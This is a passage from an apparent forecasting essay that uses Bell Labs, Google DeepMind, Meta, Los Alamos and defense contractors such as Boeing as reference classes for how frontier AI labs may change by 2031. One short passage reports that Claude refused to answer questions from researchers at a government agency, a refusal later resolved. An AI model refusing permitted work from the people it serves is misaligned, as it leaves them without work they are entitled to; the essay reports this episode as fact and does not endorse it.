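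For a five-year forecast, the pace of change matters as much as the direction. A fall of 25% per decade is about 13% in five years. IBM's output fell faster, from 1,212 papers in 1992 to 602 in 2006, but that still averages only about 22% every five years. Both declines were too gradual to count as a marked change on the publication indicator.

### Google DeepMind

Google's profits once protected DeepMind much as the telephone levy protected Bell Labs. They let its scientists do exploratory research without worrying much about revenue, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). Google was unprepared when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The next year it merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab, as the Greek site Dnews recounts in *Ντέμης Χασάμπης*.

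In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the lab had made it harder for its researchers to publish (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine the lab today releasing the 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Researchers also said DeepMind had held back work that made Google's models look weak, and work that exposed flaws in OpenAI's (Sherwood News, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*).

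The scientists' accounts match the predicted direction, but a six-month embargo is shorter than the one-year delay that would count as a marked change. Suppressing all unflattering results would count as ending a whole kind of publication, but the accounts don't establish that DeepMind did this.

The lab's choice of problems has changed more visibly. AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, won Hassabis and John Jumper a Nobel Prize. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that by July 2026 DeepMind had moved most of the program's original authors to other work, and nearly a quarter of its full-time authors had left the company. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the lab's scientific work, said that its strategy for nine years had been to pursue grand challenges, and that it had since "evolved". Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind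 broke up the AlphaFold team* gives a less worrying explanation, that AlphaFold had largely done what it was built to do and scientists elsewhere were already extending it. That explains the breakup, but not why DeepMind had moved Jumper from proteins to a group improving Google's coding tools before he left for Anthropic.

The August 2026 reorganization also reduced the lab's independence. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) explains that Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the lab without the title of chief executive and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The lab was already under clear pressure to release products, since the model Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed release dates in June and mid-July (Fortune, 2026). Jeff Dean, who left in August to start a public benefit corporation, told the New York Times that outside a public company his team could make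 decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. Dean was promoting a new venture, but his reason is what we would expect from the history of corporate laboratories.

At least one change has been towards openness. In October, British staff began protesting against contracts that forbid them to criticize Google for the rest of their lives. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* reports that by early November Google had stopped including the restriction on former employees in new hires' contracts, and an executive had told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave. Existing contracts still contain the clause.

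### Meta

Meta's original AI laboratory, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), lost ground faster. The lukewarm reception of the company's Llama 4 models in April 2025 frustrated its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its head, Alexandr Wang. Zuckerberg then created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Wang and Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub. Insiders said FAIR and the product teams were competing for computing power, according to *Meta*, an article on the Greek site Reporter.gr that relays CNBC's reporting.

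In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR, its product teams and its AI infrastructure groups. Wang wrote in his memo that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision (Sakshi Post, *Meta Cuts 600 AI Roles, Calls It Restructuring Move*, 2025). That reasoning could also have applied to TBD Lab, which held many of that summer's expensive recruits, but the cuts spared it. Keeping the newcomers while cutting FAIR suggests that Meta preferred people hired to catch up with OpenAI and Google.

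Meta's upheaval continued in 2026, when it considered cutting some teams by up to 60% and giving their work to AI agents, but cancelled a second round of layoffs after the agents disappointed (Stan, *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, 2026). In September the researcher Andrew Tulloch prepared to leave, having waited for Meta to launch its new Muse family of models and an AI assistant (Albergotti, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, 2026). Meta has shifted towards products, but the Muse family includes open-source models, so the company has not become as secretive as the Bell Labs comparison would suggest.

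Meta also parted with a group of safety specialists it had hired from the startup Virtue AI. They joined in late June and were gone by early October. A spokesperson told Gold (2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*) that the arrangement had not worked out as planned. Meta blamed a clash of working styles and said its safety work would continue (전, 2026, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*). Nobody has reported whether these specialists could have delayed a release, so the episode is evidence about staffing more than about the power of safety staff.

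### When research is the product

The main objection to this reference class is that Bell Labs was a cost to its parent, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell what their researchers produce. AT&T could cut basic physics and its customers could still make calls, but the two AI companies would soon fall behind if they stopped doing research.

This difference should slow the predicted cuts to research but speed up the predicted move toward secrecy. The labs have little reason to cut research on better models, but they have more reason than Bell had to keep it secret. Arora and colleagues say the main drawback of publishing is that it helps competitors, and a rival AI lab could use a better training method almost at once. A company can also become more secretive without shrinking its research budget. In 1989 IBM began requiring its scientists to earn 25% to 50% of their internal performance points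 from patents. Patenting rose sharply, and the company's minor technical disclosures declined.

The difference also limits how we can use the corporate figures. Arora and colleagues found that companies published less mainly because research had become less valuable to them. At the AI labs, research has become far more valuable, so any decline in publication would come mostly from secrecy, which they thought was a less likely explanation for their own data. Publication may decline at the AI labs too, but there is no reason to expect it to happen at the same speed.

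Thomas Edison's laboratory at Menlo Park may be a closer match for OpenAI and Anthropic. Gilliam's *Lessons from history's greatest R&D labs* describes how Edison considered cost and manufacturing from his earliest experiments, and built an entire lighting system that was profitable by the end of its sixth year. A laboratory like that has no tradition of pure science to lose. OpenAI began as a research nonprofit, with something closer to such a tradition, but French-Owen's account suggests that much of the move to products and secrecy had already happened by 2025.

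The objection is weaker for research that doesn't improve the next model. Some safety research and most work on proteins or fusion are like physics at Bell Labs, in that a lab could drop them and still have something to sell. The researchers who built AlphaFold were doing this kind of work when DeepMind reassigned them.

### A forecast from corporate laboratories alone

Nobody has counted how many corporate laboratories changed markedly on two of the four indicators within five years, but Bell Labs allows a crude estimate. Of the five five-year periods from 1984 to 2008, only the last is a clear case, because Bell Labs gave up whole fields of research and lost the people who worked in them. The period that includes the Lucent split is arguable. This gives a rate of one or two periods in five, or between 20% and 40%, but it comes from a single laboratory that people remember partly because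 it declined.

About 30% is a reasonable starting estimate, and there is little reason to change it for OpenAI or Anthropic. The estimate should be higher for Google DeepMind and Meta, because both have just been through the kind of reorganization that came before the changes at Bell Labs, and both face much stronger competition than AT&T did in 1984. But some of the predicted change has already happened at both companies, and only further change counts toward the forecast. About 50% for each by the end of 2031 seems fair, though anything from 35% to 65% is defensible. SpaceXAI resembles the corporate research laboratories mainly in having a large parent company, which is too little similarity to support an estimate.

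The most likely changes at Google DeepMind are that it will stop publishing some kinds of AI research altogether and that more of its senior scientists will leave. At Meta, FAIR could lose most of its remaining senior researchers or disappear as a separate group. The history of corporate laboratories provides almost no evidence on whether safety staff could delay a release. Its example of a costly promise is AT&T's pledge to keep funding basic research. AT&T never openly withdrew the pledge, but the research it covered slowly declined.

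## The case for national laboratories

The American nuclear weapons laboratories have a long record of safety problems stopping work, while startups and corporate laboratories left almost none. In 2004 the director of Los Alamos suspended all work there that he did not consider critical, and parts of its plutonium building stayed shut for nearly four years from 2013.

Los Alamos also resembles the frontier labs in its origins, which is what French-Owen's remark was about. Its elite scientists worked in secret to build a dangerous weapon before an enemy could. Many people at the AI labs likewise think their technology is dangerous and that it matters who builds it first. Governments can't ignore either technology. Jason Pruet, who directs Los Alamos's National Security AI Office, said in *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025) that AI looks increasingly likely to give nations "strategic and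 potentially decisive advantages". He wants the government to pay for AI infrastructure as it once paid for particle accelerators. His office could benefit from that spending, but many others share his view of AI. If he is right, governments will eventually want a say in what the labs publish, whom they hire and what they release.

### Public property, private managers

The United States has three nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The government owns the sites, and a contractor runs each one and employs its staff. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, funds and oversees the weapons work. According to the Department of Energy (2015), the government in principle decides what the laboratories should do and the contractor decides how. According to the National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear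 Security Enterprise* (2020), one reason for using contractors is that they can hire specialists who might not want to be federal employees.

Under this arrangement, the government can change a laboratory's culture by setting rules, and the contractor can do so by appointing managers. People who have studied Los Alamos disagree about whether the government or the contractor changed its culture more.

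### Los Alamos from 2004 to 2018

The University of California had managed Los Alamos since the 1940s. Its position weakened after 1999, when the authorities arrested Wen Ho Lee, a scientist who had copied secret weapons codes. Prosecutors dropped 58 of the 59 charges against him, but Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration to supervise the laboratories more closely. In 2003 the energy secretary announced that other organizations could bid for the university's contract.

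The stand-down came a year later. In July 2004, a laser partly blinded a student, and staff reported two classified computer disks missing. The director, Pete Nanos, then suspended work. *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes how managers sorted 384 activities by risk. Nearly all the low-risk ones resumed within about a month, but most of the 18 riskiest did not resume until sometime between October and the following February. Review teams listed more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, including over 400 that had to be resolved before work could restart.

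The disks had probably never existed. Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004) mentions reports that the mistake was in the inventory, and says that the laboratory fired four people and punished eight others over the two incidents. Nobody knows exactly what the stand-down cost, because the laboratory didn't record the hours that staff spent on it. The laboratory estimated $121 million, and the NNSA's upper bound was $370 million. Program managers told GAO that almost all the delayed programs had caught up by the end of the 2005 fiscal year. Like the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, the stand-down shows that senior managers can stop work, but not that safety staff can.

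In June 2006 a for-profit consortium took over Los Alamos, still including the university but now also the engineering firm Bechtel and two other companies. Lucibella and Levine report in *It's a Bumpy Ride to Private Management for Los Alamos, Livermore* that the university had never earned more than $7.65 million a year for running the laboratory, while the consortium received $63 million in 2008. The NNSA had offered the larger fees to attract qualified bidders, and the amount it paid each year depended on performance.

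The consortium inherited a problem with criticality safety, the work of preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions. If workers put too much plutonium in one place, a burst of radiation can kill everyone nearby. The laboratory's criticality program had failed to meet federal requirements in 2005, before the change of contractor, as shown in a staff report that the chair of an independent federal safety board sent to the energy secretary (Winokur, 2013). The consortium promised to fix this by 2007, but the date slipped to 2008, 2010 and 2011, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017).

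In August 2011 technicians placed eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them, breaking one of the most basic rules of their work. Doug Bowen, then the laboratory's leading criticality expert, told the Center that 12 of the 14 criticality staff left within about 18 months. He said they left because managers cared little for their work, and that an executive from one of the partner companies kept telling him the laboratory didn't need a criticality program. The executive did not answer the Center's requests for comment. By mid-2013 the laboratory had two full-time and two part-time qualified analysts of its own, but had calculated that it needed 17. That June the director paused work in the plutonium building.

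The engineers could not get managers to slow down, but plutonium work stopped after they left because federal rules require a criticality evaluation for each operation, and outside inspectors noticed that too few people remained to write them. An AI lab that lost its safety staff could keep training and releasing models unless a law or contract required safety staff to approve them.

In 2016 the Energy Department decided not to extend the consortium's contract and opened a new competition for it, with the winner due to take over in September 2018. Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary at the time, told the Center that safety lapses had played a part. An NNSA spokesman called the timing coincidental, in an article reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog organization. The laboratory's managers also disputed the criticism. *Scrutiny intensifies over safety at US nuclear weapons lab*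 (Bryan, 2017) quotes a memo telling employees that the plutonium facility had passed more than a dozen independent reviews. But between 2013 and 2016 the NNSA had withheld over $82 million from the contractor for safety and operational problems, more than the consortium's entire fee for 2009. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that in 2017 the laboratory still had only 10 of the 27 criticality engineers it needed.

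### Scientists, contractors or the government

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who has studied weapons scientists since 1987, blames the reformers for the decline of Los Alamos. In *The assault on Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2011), he argues that politicians mistook Lee for a typical employee and set out to cure a "culture of arrogance" that barely existed. His best example is a Los Alamos rule that required scientists scattered over several mesas to keep their disks in a central store, which almost guaranteed that some would go missing. Livermore, which had no such rule and kept much of its classified data on a secure network, did not have this problem.

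Gusterson (2012), in *Weapons labs and the inconvenient truth*, is equally critical of the consortium. He describes managers who rotated in from corporate headquarters, worried about their bonuses, and rewarded paperwork measures of safety over scientific work. They also controlled information, though the scientists had been used to academic freedom.

Gusterson's account explains the disk case well but the plutonium case less well, because the criticality program was already deficient under the university. GAO also described a long-standing attitude at the laboratory that safety precautions were cumbersome and unnecessary. Brad Lee Holian, a physicist there, told Physics Today that Los Alamos had led comparable laboratories in safety since 2000, but he had made the comparison himself while the stand-down kept him from his work. Most likely, scientists' weak safety habits predated the consortium,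 which failed to correct them and lost the specialists who might have done so.

The laboratory's managers agreed that morale had suffered but gave a different reason. Terry Wallace, who was in charge of science at Los Alamos, told Lucibella and Levine that federal expectations had changed overnight in June 2006. The annual contract rewarded compliance with federal rules, and there were none about science. He added that yearly funding for basic and energy science had grown from about $160 million to $250 million. Bowen instead remembered incentives to meet production deadlines. Both accounts suggest that managers worked towards whatever earned the fee. The NNSA later shared some of this concern. *NNSA report calls for reform of management and ops contracts* (Leone, 2022) describes an internal report that recommended ending annual award fees because they can put a company's profits in conflict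 with national security.

Lab Manager reported that an expert panel of the National Research Council mainly blamed the NNSA, whose intrusive oversight it thought had destroyed trust. Two of the panel's members told Congress in 2012 that scientists were leaving no faster than before the contractors changed, so the new management could not have done much harm. Gusterson pointed out that, by the same reasoning, federal oversight could not have done much harm either. He also thought that unhappy scientists might have stayed because they had nowhere to go in a deep recession. The staffing indicator can therefore mislead, because low turnover doesn't necessarily mean that people are content.

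Congress then appointed a panel under Norman Augustine, a former industry executive, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral. Its November 2014 report found "systemic problems in both management practices and culture", as quoted in the National Academies' *Report 3 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2019). Augustine (2016), in *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, told Congress that most of these problems stemmed from national leaders' loss of interest after the Cold War. He also described relations between the government and its contractors as dysfunctional, with officials checking individual transactions when they should have been managing the mission. But he praised the scientists' technical work.

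The Energy Department replied that it was restoring the wartime division of labor between government and laboratories. By 2020 the National Academies judged that relations were no longer dysfunctional, though some scientists still couldn't tell whose approval they needed. In the same report, the Academies date the shift in focus from mission to compliance to the early 1990s, when federal investigators arrived at the laboratories as the Cold War ended. If that is right, the most important cultural change at Los Alamos began more than a decade before the contractor changed.

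### What Livermore and Sandia can isolate

Livermore passed from the university to a similar consortium in October 2007. Its scientists, like those at Los Alamos, complain about bureaucracy and low morale. Livermore had neither Nanos nor the missing disks, so the shared complaints probably have another cause. The number of peer-reviewed papers from Livermore also fell, from 1,400 in 2005 to 800 in 2010, according to figures Gusterson takes from the New York Times. This is a drop of 43%, compared with about 13% for the established corporate publishers in the previous section.

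Layoffs and buyouts also cut Livermore's workforce from about 9,000 to 7,000 between 2006 and 2008. If output per employee had stayed the same, the laboratory would have published about 1,090 papers in 2010, so the cuts account for roughly half of the decline in papers. The new managers, the loss of experienced scientists or the extra paperwork may explain the rest. Livermore's managers pointed to a record number of industry research awards in 2009 as evidence that science was still the priority.

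Los Alamos and Livermore changed contractors within 16 months of each other and answered to the same agency, so we can't tell from these two laboratories whether the contractor or the NNSA was responsible. Sandia helps a little, because it has long been run by an industrial contractor and did not go through the same switch from a university. Staff at all three laboratories told the National Academies that administrative demands were taking time away from their technical work, so federal oversight probably explains part of the unhappiness at Los Alamos. But Sandia's work is different, since only Los Alamos and Livermore design nuclear weapons, and plutonium brings its own hazards and rules.

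Secrecy is harder to compare across laboratories. James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, published an article calling for the abolition of nuclear arms. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons lab employee fired after publishing scathing critique* (2014) reports that the laboratory then classified the article retroactively and dismissed Doyle, who had worked there for 17 years. One case can't establish a trend, but this one shows that a national laboratory can have an article classified after it is published. Private labs such as Google lack this power, though they can refuse to let a researcher publish a paper.

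### What nuclear comparisons are good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for guidance on AI policy. Its four topics are the early control of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. They do not include how the weapons laboratories changed as organizations.

Her main conclusion is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, gives examples of what to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. For example, the failure of the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy suggests that rivals will reject any AI agreement that seems to lock in one country's lead. Toby Ord drew another warning from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the wartime program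 that included Los Alamos. He argued that an AI project's key ideas would leak even if its security were as tight as the Manhattan Project's.

None of these uses helps much in estimating a base rate. A policymaker can learn from the ways AI differs from a past example, but a forecaster who counts outcomes at Los Alamos is assuming that the AI labs are similar in the ways that matter. Hatz lists several reasons to doubt this: AI is software, it develops faster, private companies lead the work, and there is no agreement about its risks like the one that followed Hiroshima. She also cites Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that nuclear weapons are a single case with a biased historical record.

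### One customer

The biggest difference is who pays. Los Alamos does research for the Energy Department, the Defense Department, NASA and the National Institutes of Health, all of which are funded by the federal government. OpenAI and Anthropic have customers and investors who can leave. A weapons laboratory that stops work for months loses time and credibility, but an AI lab that did the same could lose its market to a competitor. So we should expect AI labs to resist long stoppages more strongly than Los Alamos did.

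National laboratories and frontier AI labs also differ in how their staffing changes. Livermore lost more than a fifth of its staff in about two years, while Anthropic has hired fast enough that newcomers alone could change its culture. At the weapons laboratories, cultural change came mostly from above, through new rules and managers, while most of the scientists stayed.

The two kinds of lab also differ in age. By 2004 the main job at Los Alamos was to keep old warheads reliable without testing them, and Gusterson (2005) described weapons science as a field that had "simultaneously matured and withered". The frontier labs are closer to where Los Alamos was in the 1940s, so the record from 1999 to 2018 may be a better guide to AI labs in the 2060s than to the next five years.

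### If the government took control

Dividing that record into four five-year periods gives a rough base rate. Only 2009 to 2013 clearly shows marked change on two indicators, since most of the criticality engineers left and the consortium kept missing its promised date. The period from 2004 to 2008 is arguable. The rate is therefore 25% to 50%, but these were among the most troubled years in one laboratory's history, and researchers studied them because of the trouble. About 30% seems a fairer estimate for each frontier lab by the end of 2031, though anything from 15% to 50% is defensible. This class gives no reason to expect more change at one frontier lab than at another, because the labs differ mainly in their owners and products.

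The estimate would be much higher, perhaps 75%, for a lab that came under government control. Classification could end whole kinds of publication almost at once, and security clearance requirements could force out some researchers and deter others. Safety promises might become contract terms that cost money to break, but that would not guarantee safety, because the government can change the terms. The Los Alamos Study Group said in February 2026 that Los Alamos would have to at least double its plutonium core production, and the group has accused the NNSA of loosening safety standards to speed up the work.

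The government could control a lab without having civil servants run it. Pruet thinks industry is so far ahead that the government has to work with it. Under the weapons laboratories' model, the state could own the data centers and the trained models while OpenAI or Anthropic continued to manage the researchers. A joint public project would have a similar effect if it absorbed a lab's main work, and Hatz notes proposals modeled on the Manhattan Project and on CERN, the European physics laboratory. A project modeled on CERN would be much more open than one modeled on Los Alamos, so the forecaster would need to know which the government had chosen.

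A government takeover should barely affect the forecast unless it is likely. If it had a 5% chance of happening early enough to matter (an invented figure), the overall estimate would be 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 75%, or about 32%. National laboratories would become the better reference class if a government nationalized a lab, moved its main work into a public project, or classified most of its research. A military contract would not be enough, because the company would still decide what else to build and whom to sell it to.

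## The case for defense contractors

Lockheed Martin, the largest American weapons maker, is owned by shareholders but gets nearly three quarters of its sales from the US government. Besides influencing what the company makes, the government decides which employees receive security clearances, writes its own terms into contracts, and can ruin the company by taking its business elsewhere. If governments come to treat AI as a weapon, the labs could become similarly dependent on the state without being nationalized.

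The labs have already taken some steps toward becoming defense contractors. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Within a year it was trying to remove Anthropic from its supply chain because the company had refused a contract term.

### How one customer shapes a company

The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) notes that the department is often the only customer for a product. Military budgets shrank after the Cold War, and at a dinner in 1993 Pentagon leaders warned executives that many of their companies would not survive. Norman Augustine, who ran one of those companies and later helped lead the panel on the weapons laboratories, called the dinner the "Last Supper". During the 1990s the number of aerospace and defense prime contractors, which deal directly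 with the government, fell from 51 to 5: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing.

| Weapons category | US contractors in 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

By 1998, the number of suppliers had already reached its 2020 level in six of the ten categories the Defense Department counted, so most of the consolidation took less than a decade. Falling budgets drove much of it. Mergers averaged $10 billion to $11 billion a year when defense spending was declining, compared with $4.5 billion a year when it grew after the September 2001 attacks. The AI labs are in a fast-growing market, so they don't face the same pressure to merge.

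Consolidation also made the dependence mutual. For major weapons and equipment, the department typically awards only 15% to 40% of its spending through competition, partly because only the original manufacturer can extend or upgrade an old system. The department can't easily punish the only company that builds its tanks, but it can be tougher with AI labs because several of them sell broadly similar models.

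For risky development work, the Pentagon often uses cost-plus contracts, which repay a company's allowable costs and add a fee. These contracts protect the company financially if the project runs late, but it must keep accounts that government auditors can check and employ staff who understand the rules. Over time, this can make satisfying the customer's procedures more important to the company than finishing quickly or cheaply.

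Retired officers take jobs with defense contractors, and contractor executives take posts at the Pentagon, so each side learns how the other thinks. People have begun to move between the AI labs and the military in the same way. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024. The next year the Army commissioned executives from OpenAI and Meta as part-time lieutenant colonels.

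Some contract conditions have little to do with weapons. *Contractor FCA Risk After DEI Order Survives Court Challenge* (Fritzinger, Leonard and Prosen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration uses federal contracts to enforce employment policies. A news summary published with Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* reports that President Trump has directed federal contractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress asks about their work. A lab that takes federal money may therefore have to change how it hires and what it discloses, even if it does little military work.

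### Boeing

People have argued about Boeing's culture more than any other contractor's. In 1997 Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, a rival with a large military business. By the usual account, McDonnell Douglas executives then taught an engineering company to put costs first. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas and later became Boeing's chief executive, said in 2004 that he had intended to make Boeing run like a business rather than a great engineering firm.

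In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software acted on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left this software out of the pilots' manual. Boeing employees had also done much of the work to certify the plane, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aircraft, delegates many of its checks to the manufacturer's staff. These employees answer to the regulator but are paid by the company. Safety staff at an AI lab who are supposed to be able to delay a release are in much the same position.

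In 2020 Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture and of this delegation. The FAA appointed a panel of experts from government, airlines, manufacturers and unions, who read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, examined staff surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. Their February 2024 report made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. They found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety, and found that some staff were unsure how to report a concern. Boeing had reorganized the employees who act for the FAA to make them more independent, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used in layoffs. Forecasters could usefully ask who sets the pay of the people at an AI lab who can refuse approval.

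The panel could show that Boeing's safety culture was weak in 2023, but not that the merger had weakened it, because it had no comparable survey from before 1997 and was not trying to explain the crashes. The timing is also inconclusive, since the first crash came 21 years after the merger. Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 because Airbus was winning orders with a more fuel-efficient rival, which would have put pressure on any manufacturer. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of the crashes, had joined Boeing as an intern in the 1980s. The merger may still have mattered, since executives' habits can persist after they leave, but the other explanations are at least as direct.

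A more basic problem with using Boeing is that the MAX is a civil aircraft sold to airlines, and the Pentagon had no part in the decisions that went wrong. The crashes are therefore poor evidence about what happens when a company depends on the state, though they are good evidence that commercial pressure can overcome safety staff whom the company pays.

In January 2021, Boeing settled a criminal fraud charge over the 737 MAX partly by promising to strengthen its compliance program. In May 2024, the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. A large company can fail to keep even a promise to prosecutors when keeping it means changing how the company works.

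### From Project Maven to the blacklisting of Anthropic

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped both exclusions in February 2025, a year after OpenAI removed its ban on military uses.

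Google's reversal is a marked change on the commitments indicator in the direction this class predicts. But the Pentagon was not a large customer of either company, so neither was protecting existing revenue. They may have wanted future contracts, or changed their minds about military AI as competition with China grew.

Anthropic made the opposite choice. It signed its Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Talks on how the military could use its Claude models then failed. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. On 3 March the Pentagon, which now calls itself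 the Department of War, barred Anthropic from its supply chain under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government normally reserves the "supply chain risk" label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

The two sides describe the refusal differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms also forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If he is right, Anthropic's limits are much broader than the two it has emphasized.

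Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them because she found that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, in violation of the First Amendment. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", but Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the appeal covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority also thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term rather than because of its advocacy on AI safety.

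The appeals court relied partly on two earlier episodes, according to Steptoe. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The Pentagon feared that a similar refusal during combat could cost lives. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

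On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but Lin's injunction still blocks the other designation.

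Other labs will have noticed the harm Anthropic suffered for its refusal. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government could now use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with military needs. The contractor comparison predicts this pressure, but not that Anthropic would keep its commitment for most of a year despite the harm.

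The episode also shows a bias in the reference class. A company that refuses the Pentagon's terms usually stops being a defense contractor, so it drops out of the class. A forecaster who studies only the remaining contractors will overestimate how often companies give in.

### The state's share of revenue

Anthropic could refuse partly because it had few direct sales to lose. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* lists the company's revenue as $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in 2025, that would have been about 4% of the year's revenue. The same sum would be about 0.6% of annual revenue at the 2026 pace.

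SpaceXAI's parent, SpaceX, is much more exposed. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* reports that the US government accounts for a fifth of SpaceX's revenue, including rockets and satellites as well as AI. Zawya's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control* reports that the AI division brought in only $818 million of the company's $4.69 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The division's most important customer may soon be Anthropic, a competitor that has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Three months of those payments would be more than four times what the division earned that quarter. But a dispute with the Pentagon could threaten the rocket business, which gives Musk a reason to keep the lab's terms acceptable to the Pentagon. OpenAI and Google have not published comparable figures.

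But revenue shares understate the government's power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for every customer to comply. The department later lifted the restrictions. Anthropic could also lose private business over the supply-chain dispute. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the company warned that customers might delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protections.

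The government can stop a lab's sales without buying anything from it. This supports the claim that the state is the most powerful party the labs deal with, but it weakens the comparison with defense contractors, which depend on the government as a customer. A government that can order a product off the market is acting as a regulator, so in this respect a lab's position is more like a drug company's than Lockheed's.

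### A forecast from defense contractors alone

Boeing's record is the only one here long enough to estimate a rate from, and it suggests that large contractors change slowly. Of the six five-year periods from 1997 to 2026, the last two are the most likely to qualify as marked change on two indicators. In the first, after the crashes, Boeing moved its engineers out from under business managers and replaced its chief executive, and the FAA took back the job of clearing each new MAX for delivery. In the second, Boeing broke its agreement with the Justice Department. Neither period clearly qualifies, so the rate is probably no higher than one in three.

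About 25% is a fair estimate for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by the end of 2031, with a defensible range of 10% to 45%. The labs are new to defense work and have more left to change than Boeing did, which should raise the estimate, but they earn so little from the government that they can still give up the work. For SpaceXAI, 35% seems better because its parent would find that much harder. The range is wider, from 15% to 55%, because nobody outside the company knows how much the AI division sells to the government.

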